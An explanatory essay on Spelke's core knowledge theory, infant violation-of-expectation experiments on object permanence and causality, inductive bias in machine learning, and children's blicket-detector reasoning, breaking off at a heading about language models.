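# Core knowledge, intuitive physics and whether AI systems should be built with object-based causal models

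## Core knowledge, inductive bias and the question for machines

Core knowledge is a theory in developmental psychology about where human understanding of the world begins. Its best-known proponent, the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, holds that infants start life with a few specialised mental systems. Each represents one kind of thing, such as objects or agents, and guides what the child later learns about it. The theory grew out of laboratory studies of what babies look at and reach for, and is now part of a debate about artificial intelligence. People often pick up a new game or tool within minutes. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) attributed part of that speed to "start-up software" present early in life, and proposed that machines meant to learn as people do should have something similar. This software includes intuitive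 physics, the everyday, untaught ability to predict how physical things will behave. Researchers still dispute whether machines need such a start and, if so, who or what should supply it.

### The six systems

Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six core knowledge systems. The object system represents bodies that hold together, move along unbroken paths, do not pass through one another and continue to exist when hidden. The agent system represents beings that move by themselves, cause changes in things and take efficient routes to their goals. The place system records the distances and directions of the surroundings for navigation. The number system represents roughly how many items a set contains. The geometry or form system, the least studied of the six, represents the shapes that people and animals use to recognise kinds of things, perhaps especially plants. The social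 system represents people as sharing attention and emotion with one another and forming lasting bonds.

Objects and agents matter most for the argument about machines, and the proposed knowledge of both is abstract and limited. The object system applies equally to a car and a grape, but on Spelke's account it does not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe, because young infants keep track of where a thing is and how it moves and make little use of what it looks like. The agent system covers a person, a hen or an animated character. It includes the expectation that an agent has some goal and will not waste effort in reaching it, but three-month-olds do not know which goals people usually have. Agents are also bodies, so the expectation that objects cannot pass through walls applies to them too.

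Spelke (1994) proposed a modest sense of "knowledge", in which a creature knows something when it systematically draws on it to infer what it cannot perceive, for instance that a ball is still behind a screen. Core systems fall between perception and belief. They run automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but they represent properties that nobody can see directly, such as solidity or intention. Spelke also holds that they stay the same throughout life and that humans share them with other animals. Among the critics Spelke (2024) answered in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, nine wanted to add more core systems, while the vision scientist Brian Scholl argued that core knowledge is simply part of perception.

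### Inductive bias and sample efficiency

Even knowledge this limited can help someone learn quickly, because any finite set of observations fits many generalisations, and the observations alone cannot settle which one to adopt. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of these generalisations over others. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that this preference may take many forms, including the wiring of a neural network. In a Bayesian model, which weighs hypotheses by their probability, it takes the form of a prior, a probability distribution that the modeller fixes before the data come in.

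Every learner needs an inductive bias. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarises the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose and that any algorithm that generalises better on some problems generalises worse on others. A well-chosen bias improves sample efficiency, meaning that the learner needs less experience to reach a given level of performance, but it usually makes the learner less flexible.

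### A dot on a grid

In a small numerical example, a dot moves on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap round, so that a dot leaving on the right comes back on the left. At each step the dot receives one of four commands, A, B, C or D, and moves one cell. Each command stands for a fixed direction, but the learner does not know which. The learner must predict where the dot will go.

One program stores every case separately. A record of command A moving the dot right from one cell doesn't help it predict what A does in the next cell, so it needs all 256 transitions (64 cells × 4 commands) to predict every move. Another program assumes that the dot is a single lasting object and that a given command shifts it the same way from every cell. It needs only four transitions, one for each command.

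The ratio between the two figures is 64, the number of ways of sliding the grid onto itself. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved a similar result for a standard method of fitting functions to data. If a finite group of transformations leaves the true function unchanged, building that fact into the method effectively multiplies the number of samples by the size of the group.

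Now add another dot, of a different colour, with its own command at each step, and let the two pass through each other. The memorising program faces 64 × 64 pairs of positions and 4 × 4 pairs of commands, or 65,536 transitions. The program that assumes lasting objects still needs to see only four moves. It is worth working out where the saving comes from. Suppose a program assumed only that the whole picture can slide without any change in the rules. It would still treat every arrangement of the two dots as a new case, and would need 65,536 / 64 = 1,024 transitions. Treating the dots as separate things that do not affect each other cuts this to eight moves, four for each dot. Treating them as two things of the same kind cuts it to four. Each further dot multiplies the memoriser's burden by 256 and adds nothing to the other program's. (If the dots could collide, it would have to see some collisions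 too.)

These results depend on each command shifting the dot by the same amount wherever it is. In a different one-dot world, each combination of cell and command could have a fixed destination, drawn once at random from the 64 cells. The memorising program would still predict every move correctly after observing all 256 transitions. After observing four jumps, the object program would extrapolate to the other 252 cases and get about four of them right by chance. More data would not help, because no single shift per command fits the table of destinations. If the destinations changed at random at every step, no program could do better than a one-in-64 chance of guessing correctly, but the object program would still make definite predictions.

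*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) derives a general lower bound on a model's error when the true function lacks a symmetry built into the model. For example, a digit-reading program that ignores rotation correctly reads an upside-down 0 as a 0, but it also reads an upside-down 6 as a 6 when it should read it as a 9.

A wrong assumption does more harm the more firmly the learner holds it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) contrasts restrictions, which rule out some solutions, with soft biases, which only rank them. A soft version of the object program would at first predict the same shift everywhere, then switch to memorising after a few jumps contradicted that prediction. Much of the worry about building knowledge into machines therefore applies less to soft biases than to restrictions.

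In *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) studied a similar grid, with walls and a simulated taxi that picks up passengers. In the usual description, the learner has to discover cell by cell where the taxi is blocked. Diuk and colleagues instead described the scene as objects belonging to classes (taxi, passenger, destination, wall) and stated the rules for classes: a taxi touching a wall to its north does not move when told to go north, wherever the wall stands. They proved a limit on how many changes their algorithm must observe before it can predict the outcome of an action. The limit grows with the number of conditions and effects in the rules and does not depend on the number of cells.

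Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *From Priors to Predictions*, varied the assumption built into the network. They used puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. When the network's units stood for single tiles, linked to their neighbours, it trained on two to six examples per puzzle and solved 9 of 75, all with local rules such as shifting or reflecting. One harder puzzle requires the solver to turn patches of fewer than three tiles green. The network learned that rule from four examples once its units stood for whole patches, each with a colour and a size. When the units didn't suit the puzzle, the network made errors like those that people make on the same puzzles, such as going by colour and overlooking size. This is good evidence that a suitable inductive bias helps, but weaker evidence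 about how to get one, since the researchers supplied the candidate descriptions and choosing what to count as an object is much of the difficulty.

### World models and object-based causal models

Both grid programs contain a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry mental working models of the physical world. The term is now used so widely that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines it by function, as a model that takes in the history so far, and optionally some candidate actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve. The memoriser's table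 of 256 entries meets this definition, although it contains no representation of a dot.

An object-based causal model represents a scene as separate, lasting objects and specifies how they act on one another, so that it can predict the effect of an action. A familiar example is the physics engine of a video game, which uses the positions, masses and motions of objects to compute where they will be a moment later.

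*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) defines a causal model as any model that distinguishes an agent's actions from what the agent merely observes. Suppose someone else controls the dot and always sends it right when it is in the top row. A program that watches the dot without access to the commands will learn that dots in the top row go right. Its forecasts will be perfect as long as that person controls the dot, but it won't be able to predict what a command to go down would do. The Shanghai team makes a similar point about video generators, which can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be poor guides to action.

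Objects and causes are therefore separate ingredients. The 256-entry table is causal because it has an entry for every command, but it contains no objects. Adding objects allows knowledge about one thing to transfer to another. Lange and Kording observe that everyday things come in types with similar causal properties, so someone who knows what cups do can guess what bowls will do.

### Three claims

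People who argue about core knowledge and machines often conflate three claims: that humans have this knowledge, that it is innate, and that engineers should build it into machines. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

A three-month-old who expects hidden objects to persist has already spent three months looking at objects, so the expectation may have been learned. Spelke's revised definition calls a cognitive system innate if it works on the infant's first effective informational encounters with the things it applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. To apply that definition, researchers need control over what a creature has experienced, which is why newborns and specially reared animals are so important to the debate. One critic, Reid, suggests that even newborns have already learned from light that reached them in the womb. Spelke replies that rats and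 chicks kept in the dark perceive the world at birth at least as well as human newborns do.

Nativists have long held that the mind starts out with concepts of particular domains, such as objects or agents, while empiricists hold that it starts with senses and general ways of learning and gets its concepts from experience. Lake and colleagues take no side, because a child who faces a new task can use the concepts it already has, whether they are innate or learned.

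Even if the nativists are right about infants, it does not follow that engineers should build core knowledge into machines. Evolution equipped animals that have to act soon after birth with little experience, whereas a machine may have the whole internet to train on. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025), a mathematical study, finds that concepts make up for scarce data and lose their value once data are abundant. Battaglia and colleagues favour building in structure, but grant that cheap data and computing power make it rational to give up some sample efficiency for flexibility. Lake and colleagues say that their article has little bearing on AI research that takes no inspiration from people.

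The case for building knowledge into AI systems is strongest where experience stays scarce, as with a new game or a rare breakdown. The Shanghai team notes that the most important events in physical systems may never appear in a fixed training set. But this is an engineering argument, and it would hold even if human infants had to learn about objects from scratch.

We also can't infer how humans learn from how machines learn. A network that learned about objects from video would prove that such learning is possible, but babies might learn differently. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) similarly argues that the success of neural language models is not evidence against innate biases in humans, and that it widens the range of biases researchers might look for.

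### Built in, learned or constructed

A learner can get structure in three ways. A designer or evolution can build it in. The learner can acquire it from earlier experience, which for most current AI systems means pretraining, or training on a large, general body of data before the task they are tested on. Or the learner can construct it by reasoning during the task. Lange and Kording think people do this constantly, building new causal models when they encounter unfamiliar situations.

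On the grid, the programmer might write in the rule that a command has the same effect everywhere. A second program might start without that rule and learn it by training on thousands of other grids. A third might start with no expectation about this grid, infer a possible rule after A moves the dot right from three different cells, and then test it. A program can also combine these routes. Do and colleagues remark that innate core knowledge and concepts learned from experience are compatible, and that human reasoning may need both.

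The Shanghai team relies on learning because it thinks ordinary internet video already contains implicit evidence that hidden objects persist, solid objects keep their shape and causes precede effects. It also thinks the diversity of the training data limits what a model can achieve. Whether training extracts this structure in a usable form is an empirical question.

The routes differ in what they require. The programmer's rule needs no data, but it fails if the dots jump. The practised program may have seen millions of transitions before the test. The program that works out a rule needs a few extra observations, more computation, and some prior preference for simple rules. The first two could both predict every move on the new grid after seeing just four, so an observer who saw only the test could not tell them apart.

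## What infants expect of hidden objects

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months do not look for a toy that someone has covered with a cloth, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that, for young infants, an object stops existing once it is hidden. Other psychologists suspected that the babies knew where the toy was but could not combine two actions, moving the cloth and then taking the toy. To find out who was right, researchers needed a test that did not depend on what infants can do with their hands.

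One way to study what infants expect is the violation-of-expectation test. Researchers show an infant two events, one physically possible and one impossible, and time how long the infant looks at each. Infants tend to look longer at things that are new or surprising to them. If they look longer at the impossible event, and no other difference between the events explains why, they presumably expected something else to happen.

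### The rotating screen

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tested 21 infants aged between four months, 24 days and five months, 26 days. Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage, where a hinged wooden screen swung up and down like a drawbridge. The parent wore glasses that blocked their view of the stage. Two observers, who also could not see it, pressed a button whenever the infant looked at the stage.

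At first, the infant saw only the screen. It lay flat towards the infant, swung up and away 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, and then swung back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds or had watched for two minutes. The trials continued until the infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half that of the first three. Psychologists call this loss of interest habituation, and it took about seven trials.

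The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. The infants could see it while the screen lay flat, but the screen hid it as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box, and came back. In the impossible event, it carried on through the full 180 degrees, apparently through the box, and then swung back to reveal the box standing where it had been. (The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch, unnoticed, to an identical stage with no box.)

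The impossible event repeated the screen movement the infants had grown tired of, while the possible event showed a new, shorter one. An infant who forgot about the box as soon as it disappeared should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. The infants instead looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004). Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, out of the screen's way, and showed no overall preference.

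Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that the infants knew that the box was still there and that one solid thing cannot pass through another. An infant needs both expectations to find the event odd, so the test can support both, but if infants fail it, the result doesn't show which one they lack.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger babies. Twelve infants of about four and a half months looked at the impossible event for 29.2 seconds on average and at the possible one for 17.7. Twelve others, who saw the same movements with no box, looked at the full rotation for 15.1 seconds and at the shorter one for 16.2. Infants of about three and a half months showed no preference as a group, but Baillargeon then noticed that only those who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event. Dividing a sample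 after seeing the results can easily produce patterns from noise, so Baillargeon ran the test again with 24 new infants and a Mr Potato Head in place of the box. The quick habituators again looked longer at the impossible event (22.0 seconds against 14.2), but they were only half the group, so at this age the expectation is either patchy or hard to detect.

### Rods, balls and four principles

To expect a box to persist, an infant must first see it as one thing. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed 16 infants, just under four months old on average, a rod sliding from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed them a complete rod and two short rods with a gap between them. The infants looked much longer at the short rods and showed little new interest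 in the complete one. If they had taken in only the visible surfaces, they should have found the short rods familiar, because these looked much like the parts they had already seen. Another 16 infants, who had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved, looked equally at both.

The effect depended on motion. When the rod stood still, infants showed no sign of seeing it as connected, although its ends had the same colour and lined up perfectly. This counted against the Gestalt psychologists, who thought that people are born with a tendency to see the simplest and most regular shape. The effect with moving rods also counted against Piaget, who thought that infants build up their idea of an object by acting on things, since these infants had hardly begun to reach. In a later experiment that Spelke describes, Kellman and colleagues found that the rod itself had to move through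 the room. They moved the infants' chairs so that a moving rod stayed in the same place in the infants' field of view, and the infants still connected its ends. The infants did not connect the ends of a stationary rod, even when their own movement made its image shift.

Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, studied objects that disappear completely. Four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen, then saw it on the floor when the screen was removed. The experimenters then put a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. The infants saw the ball either on the shelf or on the floor underneath, which it could have reached only by passing through the shelf. They looked longer at the ball on the floor, even though it had always landed there before. In another version, also described by Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) in *Object individuation in young infants*,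 the experimenters held the ball above a gap in a raised surface before dropping it out of sight. Infants looked longer when a ball too wide for the gap appeared below.

In the same experiments, infants who looked longer at a ball that had apparently passed through a shelf did not seem bothered by one hanging in mid-air. They also had no clear expectation that a moving object would keep going in the same direction. Spelke et al. (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, also found that infants understand continuity before inertia. They proposed that children's knowledge of physics develops around a few principles that never change.

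Three of these principles describe what the object system represents: cohesion (an object holds together), continuity (it follows an unbroken path, even out of sight) and solidity (two objects cannot be in the same place at once). Some researchers treat solidity as part of continuity, because an object's path has to be clear of other objects as well as unbroken. Another principle, contact, is that objects affect each other's motion only if they touch. Cohesion and continuity are close to the object program's assumptions about the dot on the grid.

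Infants also use continuity to work out how many objects there are. Spelke describes an experiment in which objects came into view alternately from behind two screens, and nothing crossed the gap between them. Infants looked longer if removing the screens revealed only one object, since one object could not have crossed the gap unseen. Fei Xu and Susan Carey used a single wide screen, with a toy duck appearing at one end and a child's shoe at the other. Ten-month-olds were no more surprised to find one object behind it than two. They looked longer at a duck and a shoe than at two identical shoes, which shows that they had noticed the difference, but they did not use it to work out that there were two objects.

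In a 1973 study that Spelke recounts, William Ball showed infants one object going behind a screen and another then starting to move. When they later saw the whole event without the screen, they looked longer if the objects did not touch. Van de Walle (1998) found that infants extend the contact principle to shadows, which do not obey it. This mistake would be hard to explain if infants simply kept a record of how each kind of thing behaves.

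### Surprise and learning

These studies show that infants notice when objects behave unexpectedly, but not whether noticing helps them learn. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson tested this in 2015. They showed 11-month-olds a ball rolling towards a wall. For some infants the wall stopped the ball, and for others the ball appeared to pass through it. An experimenter then showed the infants that the ball squeaked. Those who had seen the impossible event learned to connect the ball with the noise, while the others showed no sign of having learned this.

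Surprise also affected how infants played. After watching a toy apparently pass through a wall, they tended to bang it on the table, and after watching one float without support, they tended to drop it. General excitement does not easily explain this, because the infants' actions matched the particular violation they had seen. Spelke points out that adults watching a magic trick assume they missed something and watch more carefully next time, whereas these infants investigated the toy.

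Stahl and Feigenson's experiments are the most direct evidence that expectations about objects help infants learn, by drawing their attention to whatever they have not yet understood. The experiments don't show where the expectations came from, since a child who had learned about solidity from experience could benefit from surprise in the same way. In their 2024 overview of the violation-of-expectation method, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon likewise write that surprise prompts infants to revise their working model of the world. They also describe the brain and behavioural measures that researchers now use alongside looking time.

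### Do long looks mean surprise?

Some researchers don't accept that infants look longer because an event is impossible. Infants often, but not always, prefer to look at new things. According to a widely used account by Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames, infants prefer to keep looking at something until they have taken it in, and only then move on to something new. This is a problem for the rotating-screen experiment, because the impossible event repeats the movement from the habituation trials. An infant who had not finished taking in that movement would look longer at the impossible event without noticing that anything was wrong.

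Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tried to separate these explanations. They divided 36 infants into three groups and habituated each group to a different event: the full rotation with no box, the screen stopping at the box, or the screen passing through it. Every infant then saw all three events and the short rotation with no box. If impossibility matters, infants should look longer at the screen passing through the box, whichever event they were habituated to. If only novelty and familiarity matter, looking time should depend on whether the screen's movement or the presence of the box has changed since habituation.

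The results favoured novelty and familiarity as explanations. Once the statistical model included those changes, adding impossibility did not improve it (p = 0.92). Infants in the group that repeated the original experiment looked at the possible event for 18.7 seconds and the impossible one for 13.9, the opposite of the 1985 result, although the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, Bogartz and colleagues gave some infants three trials to get used to a movement and others seven. Those with fewer trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement, as the Hunter and Ames account predicts. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen reached a similar conclusion about eight-month-olds in the same issue of the journal.

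But the familiarity account does not easily explain the results from the earlier control groups. Infants habituated to the full rotation may then look longer at it or at the shorter one, depending on whether they prefer familiar or new movements. A newly added box may make them look longer at both rotations, but by the same amount, so the difference in looking time should be the same with or without the box. Baillargeon's four-and-a-half-month-olds looked at the full rotation 11.5 seconds longer than at the shorter one when the box was there, and 1.1 seconds less when it was not. To explain this, a defender of the familiarity account has to add that the box changes how infants respond to the rotation, or that most of the infants who preferred familiar things were assigned by chance to the same group.

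Bogartz and colleagues suggested that the 1985 sample contained more infants who preferred the familiar rotation. To support this, they sorted the infants in their own experiment by whether they looked longer at the full or the short rotations, and reported that those who preferred full rotations reproduced the original result. This argument is nearly circular, because the impossible event is one of the full rotations. They had better evidence from a separate analysis, where they found that preferences varied between infants more than chance would explain.

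Another way to avoid the problem is to leave out habituation. In 2004, Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner gave four-month-olds only test trials, and the infants still looked longer at impossible events. Because the infants had not been habituated to an earlier event, a lingering interest in something familiar cannot explain the result.

Marshall Haith raised a different worry, that the infants might be responding to a fading visual trace of the box instead of remembering it. In the 1985 experiment, the screen reached the box about three seconds after hiding it. That is a long time for an afterimage to last in an ordinary lit scene, but it does not prove that the infants remembered a solid object in a particular place.

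*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies from many laboratories, following an analysis plan registered in advance. It compared how much longer infants looked at unexpected events than at expected ones with how much longer they looked at visually new events than at familiar ones. The two effects did not go together, as they should have if infants looked longer at impossible events only because the sights were new. According to a summary by OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University, the infants' age best predicted how long they looked at unexpected events, while how quickly they had lost interest earlier best predicted how long they looked at visually new ones.

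This is the best available answer to Bogartz and colleagues, because it does not depend on any one experiment. It leaves open what the infants were expecting, and the link with age fits a learned expectation at least as well as an innate one. Individual findings may also be wrong. Bremner et al. rolled a ball behind a screen towards an obstruction and tracked where infants looked when it reappeared on the far side. The infants did not look longer at the ball in this impossible position, and in a second experiment they preferred a ball in a position that was possible but new. In *ManyBabies 5*, Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023) wrote up a plan, before collecting any data, for a large study across laboratories of when infants switch from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones. A good theory of that switch would make it much easier to design tests in which familiarity and impossibility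 would not both lead infants to look longer at the same event.

### Newborns and toddlers

If infants are born with the object principles, newborns should show them. On the rod test, however, newborns give no sign of seeing an ordinary moving rod as complete behind its block, which suggests that this ability develops between birth and four months. Alternatively, newborns may have the ability but not see the motion well enough to use it. Spelke favours this explanation and cites experiments in which newborns did see the rod as a whole when it moved stroboscopically, in a rapid series of jumps. The superior colliculus, a structure deep in the brain, handles this kind of motion, and Spelke thinks it may be working before the visual cortex is ready.

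The stroboscopic result shows that newborns can connect the ends of a rod under the right conditions, but not whether they know that hidden things are solid. In 1987 Baillargeon left the origin of such expectations open. Infants might be born with the idea that objects persist, or with a way of learning it from a few observations. Even babies who cannot yet grasp often reach towards things, and they may notice their own hands passing in front of and behind objects. Looking-time studies cannot rule out that infants learn from such observations, so researchers also turned to newly hatched chicks.

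In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood and colleagues turned the falling-ball test into a search game in which children had to find the ball after it dropped out of sight. Two-year-olds failed, although four-month-olds seem to know that a ball can't fall through a shelf. This failure can't be explained the way Piaget's results usually are, by an inability to coordinate two simple actions, because two-year-olds can do that.

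A better explanation is that the tasks require different things. In the looking test, the infant sees where the ball ended up and only has to notice that something is wrong. In the search game, the child has to work out in advance where the ball must be, remember it, and act on it. A weak or fleeting memory of the shelf might be enough for looking but not for searching. This explanation may well be right, but it makes the early knowledge much less useful than it first appeared. Lake and colleagues want start-up software that helps a learner act in a new situation, and an expectation that lets a child spot an oddity at four months but not find a ball at two years is only part of that.

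The psychologists Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler complained that the case for early object knowledge puts rich interpretations on a lean measure, infants' looking. Spelke replied that infants look at things to explore them, and that the evidence also comes from other behavior. She says that studies of reaching support all the findings about objects, and that young animals show similar knowledge in how they move.

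### The dispute over *What Babies Know*

Adolph and Schmuckler wrote one of 25 commentaries on Spelke's book *What Babies Know*. Some of the commentators accepted much of the evidence but disagreed about what core knowledge is or how infants come to have it.

Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution and never explains how it develops. Natural selection might explain why expecting solid objects is useful to an animal, but each animal's brain still has to develop that expectation. Spelke answers that their standard is impossible to meet, because it requires researchers to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until someone rules it out, and no experimenter can remove all stimulation from a living animal. Spelke also finds their definition of learning far too broad. They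 define it as any change in function that results from experience, which would include the effects of a concussion.

Spelke suggests a possible mechanism. Before fetal mice ever see anything, their eyes send waves of activity to the brain that resemble the flow of images past a moving animal. Spelke speculates that the brain may similarly rehearse the motions and collisions of solid bodies before birth. This is only a guess at present, so Moore and Lewkowicz are right that the theory has a gap. But the gap is not evidence that infants learn the object principles by watching objects.

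Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think that Spelke is right about innateness but attributes too little to it. They argue that the debate should be about everything unlearned that people use to acquire concepts, whether or not it belongs to a core system. This might include biases in attention, rules of thumb for particular subjects, and basic distinctions such as that between an individual and a kind. Some of it might not appear until well after birth. They ask, for example, how anyone could acquire the idea that things might have been otherwise without already having some inkling of it.

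Spelke keeps the list short because the more concepts a child starts with, the more combinations the child has to search through to learn a new one. The book calls this the curse of a compositional mind. Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have vastly more concepts than infants and still learn. They think further structure helps by limiting which combinations a learner tries. On this view, having more concepts speeds up learning only if something also ranks the possibilities. For Spelke, much of that ranking comes from language, because the words used most often around a child pick out the concepts worth having.

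Spelke partly concedes the point about the idea of possibility. When a rat finds a familiar path blocked, cells in its brain that represent places fire in sequences that match several alternative routes, and the surrounding brain activity differs from that of a real journey. So animals may well have an innate way of representing what could happen, but Spelke maintains that it builds on the core system for places.

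Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, suggests that infants may not need any knowledge of objects beyond what vision itself provides. Adults' visual systems divide a scene into objects and keep track of them when they pass out of sight, without deliberate thought. This tracking shares some peculiarities with that of infants. Infants lose track of things that do not hold together, which led researchers to discover that adults' visual tracking suffers when an object splits in two. That finding led to an experiment in which infants lost track of how much cracker there was when a single cracker broke in two.

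Scholl admits that the match is imperfect. For example, infants seem to distinguish characters who help from those who hinder, and nobody has shown that vision alone does this. Spelke grants that perception explains a good deal about objects, but finds it hard to see how it could explain navigating to an unseen place or remembering how two people are related. Spelke also argues that perception, unlike core knowledge, improves with practice.

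Spelke prefers an account in which the infant mind runs something like a video game's physics engine, but this does not settle the matter. Scholl notes that a physics engine can also take in facts unrelated to vision. For example, an adult who learns that the blocks of one colour are heavier than the rest can use that to predict which way a stack will fall.

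## What infants and young children make of causes and goals

An infant who expects objects to be solid and lasting still has to work out what makes them move and what the people moving them are trying to do. Causes and goals are invisible, so researchers compare how infants respond to events that look almost alike but differ in what caused them or in what someone wanted.

### One brick hits another

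In the 1940s the psychologist Albert Michotte showed adults a shape that moved up to a second shape and stopped, and then the second shape moved off. The adults said they could see the first shape push the second, even though they knew the shapes were only lights on a wall. A gap or a delay between the movements spoiled the impression. Michotte called this event launching, and proposed that people have an innate mechanism for detecting it and derive all their later ideas of cause from it.

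Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble adapted launching for six-month-olds in 1987. One group of infants watched a film in which a red brick hit a green one, which moved off at once. Another group saw the same movements with a half-second delay between them. When the infants had lost interest, Leslie and Keeble played each film backwards, so that the green brick moved first. This reversed the direction and order of the movements in both films, but in the launching film it also made the green brick the one that did the hitting. *The perception of causality in infancy* (Saxe and Carey, 2006) reports that infants regained interest in the reversed launching film but not in the reversed film with the delay.

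This suggests that infants distinguish an object that acts from the object it acts on. However, the philosophy lecture *Detecting Launching* cautions that the infants' ability to tell two kinds of film apart does not establish that they saw one brick cause the other to move, and that adults' reports of their own experience are not a reliable guide either.

Saxe and Carey accept that infants see launching as causal by six months, but they found no good evidence that the ability is innate. Four-month-olds notice a gap or delay in a launching event, which shows only that they are sensitive to contact and timing. A later experiment found that even newborns prefer to look at launching, but they too may be responding to the pattern without seeing it as causal.

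Saxe and Carey also reject Michotte's idea that launching is the source of all causal knowledge, because infants use other information as soon as they show any causal understanding. In one experiment, a medium-sized cylinder rolled into a toy bug and pushed it to the middle of its track. Infants of six and a half months then looked longer when a small cylinder sent the bug all the way to the end than when a large one did. In another, seven-month-olds watched a ball and a furry tail bounce around together. When the two later lay apart, the infants looked more at the tail, as if they expected it to move again. Six-month-olds also look longer when an object starts moving without contact, but not when a person does.

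Infants probably learn some of this. According to Baillargeon, in *Infants' understanding of the physical world*, infants of two and a half months already expect a stationary object to move when hit and otherwise to stay where it is. At about eight months they start to expect anything taller than it is wide to stay put even when hit, which is wrong for many tall objects. Baillargeon suggests that they get this idea when they begin to pull themselves up on table legs and cot bars.

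In *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022), ten-month-olds did not seem to attribute a launched object's motion solely to the object that hit it. Infants seem to expect things that move by themselves to have something inside, so if they thought a launched object moved only because it was hit, they should not mind finding it hollow. Yet they looked longer at a hollow, fur-covered object that had been launched than at a hollow, plain box that had done the launching. When one object stayed in contact with another and carried it along, which is called entraining, infants did attribute the motion to the object doing the carrying. Kominsky concludes that infants represent causes in several separate ways, which makes it harder to speak of a single core concept.

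### Finding the blickets

Infants can only watch a launching event, but older children can reason about a machine and experiment with it. In 2000 Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a machine that lights up or plays music when particular objects, called blickets, are on it. Children have to work out which objects are blickets. The machine can follow an OR rule, where any one blicket starts it, or an AND rule, where all the blickets must be on it at once.

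In an example with three objects, A, B and C, the machine needs A and B together. Before any tests, there are 11 possible explanations. Under an OR rule, the blickets could be any of seven groups (one object, two or all three). An AND rule adds four more explanations, one for each group of two or three. Each test rules out the explanations that don't fit its result.

| Test | Machine | Explanations left | Number |
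|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Off | B; C; either B or C; any AND rule | 7 |
| B alone | Off | C; any AND rule | 5 |
| A and B together | On | A and B together | 1 |

The child now knows that C is not a blicket without having touched it. The machine started without C, so it does not need C, and if the rule were that C works alone, the machine would have stayed off. But this inference holds only if the child assumes that the machine follows either an OR rule or an AND rule. A child who also considered "A and B together, or else C alone" would still have to test C. Psychologists call a belief about which kinds of rule are possible an overhypothesis. It is an inductive bias that a learner can carry from one machine to the next.

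*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) measures the information in a test as log₂(explanations before ÷ explanations after). The two failures in the table gave 0.65 and 0.49 bits, and the last test gave 2.32. If the machine had followed an OR rule with A as a blicket, A alone would have started it, and that test would have cut the 11 explanations to four, a gain of 1.46 bits. AND rules tend to take longer to find because most early tests fail to start the machine, and each failure rules out few explanations.

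Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues nevertheless found in 2014 that preschool children seem to be better than adults at learning AND rules from a demonstration. Learners who watch A fail alone, and then see A and C start the machine together, could conclude either that C works by itself or that the machine needs both. The two explanations fit these results equally well, so the learners' choice depends on what they already believed, which could explain why children and adults differ.

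Suppose they had earlier seen other objects on the machine, and that this evidence favoured an AND rule by three to one. A learner who initially considered the two rules equally likely will now favour AND by three to one, while a learner who initially favoured OR by nine to one will still favour OR by three to one. On this account, adults do worse because they have more experience. If most things in their lives work with a single switch or key, expecting one cause is sensible but wrong for this machine.

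Children's exploration fits this account. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children experiment with blicket machines. The children averaged about as many actions under an AND rule (12.45) as under an OR rule (12.39). Adults in the experiment by Samiei and colleagues ran more tests under an AND rule (9.6) than under an OR rule (6.4).

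### Adults and language models at the machine

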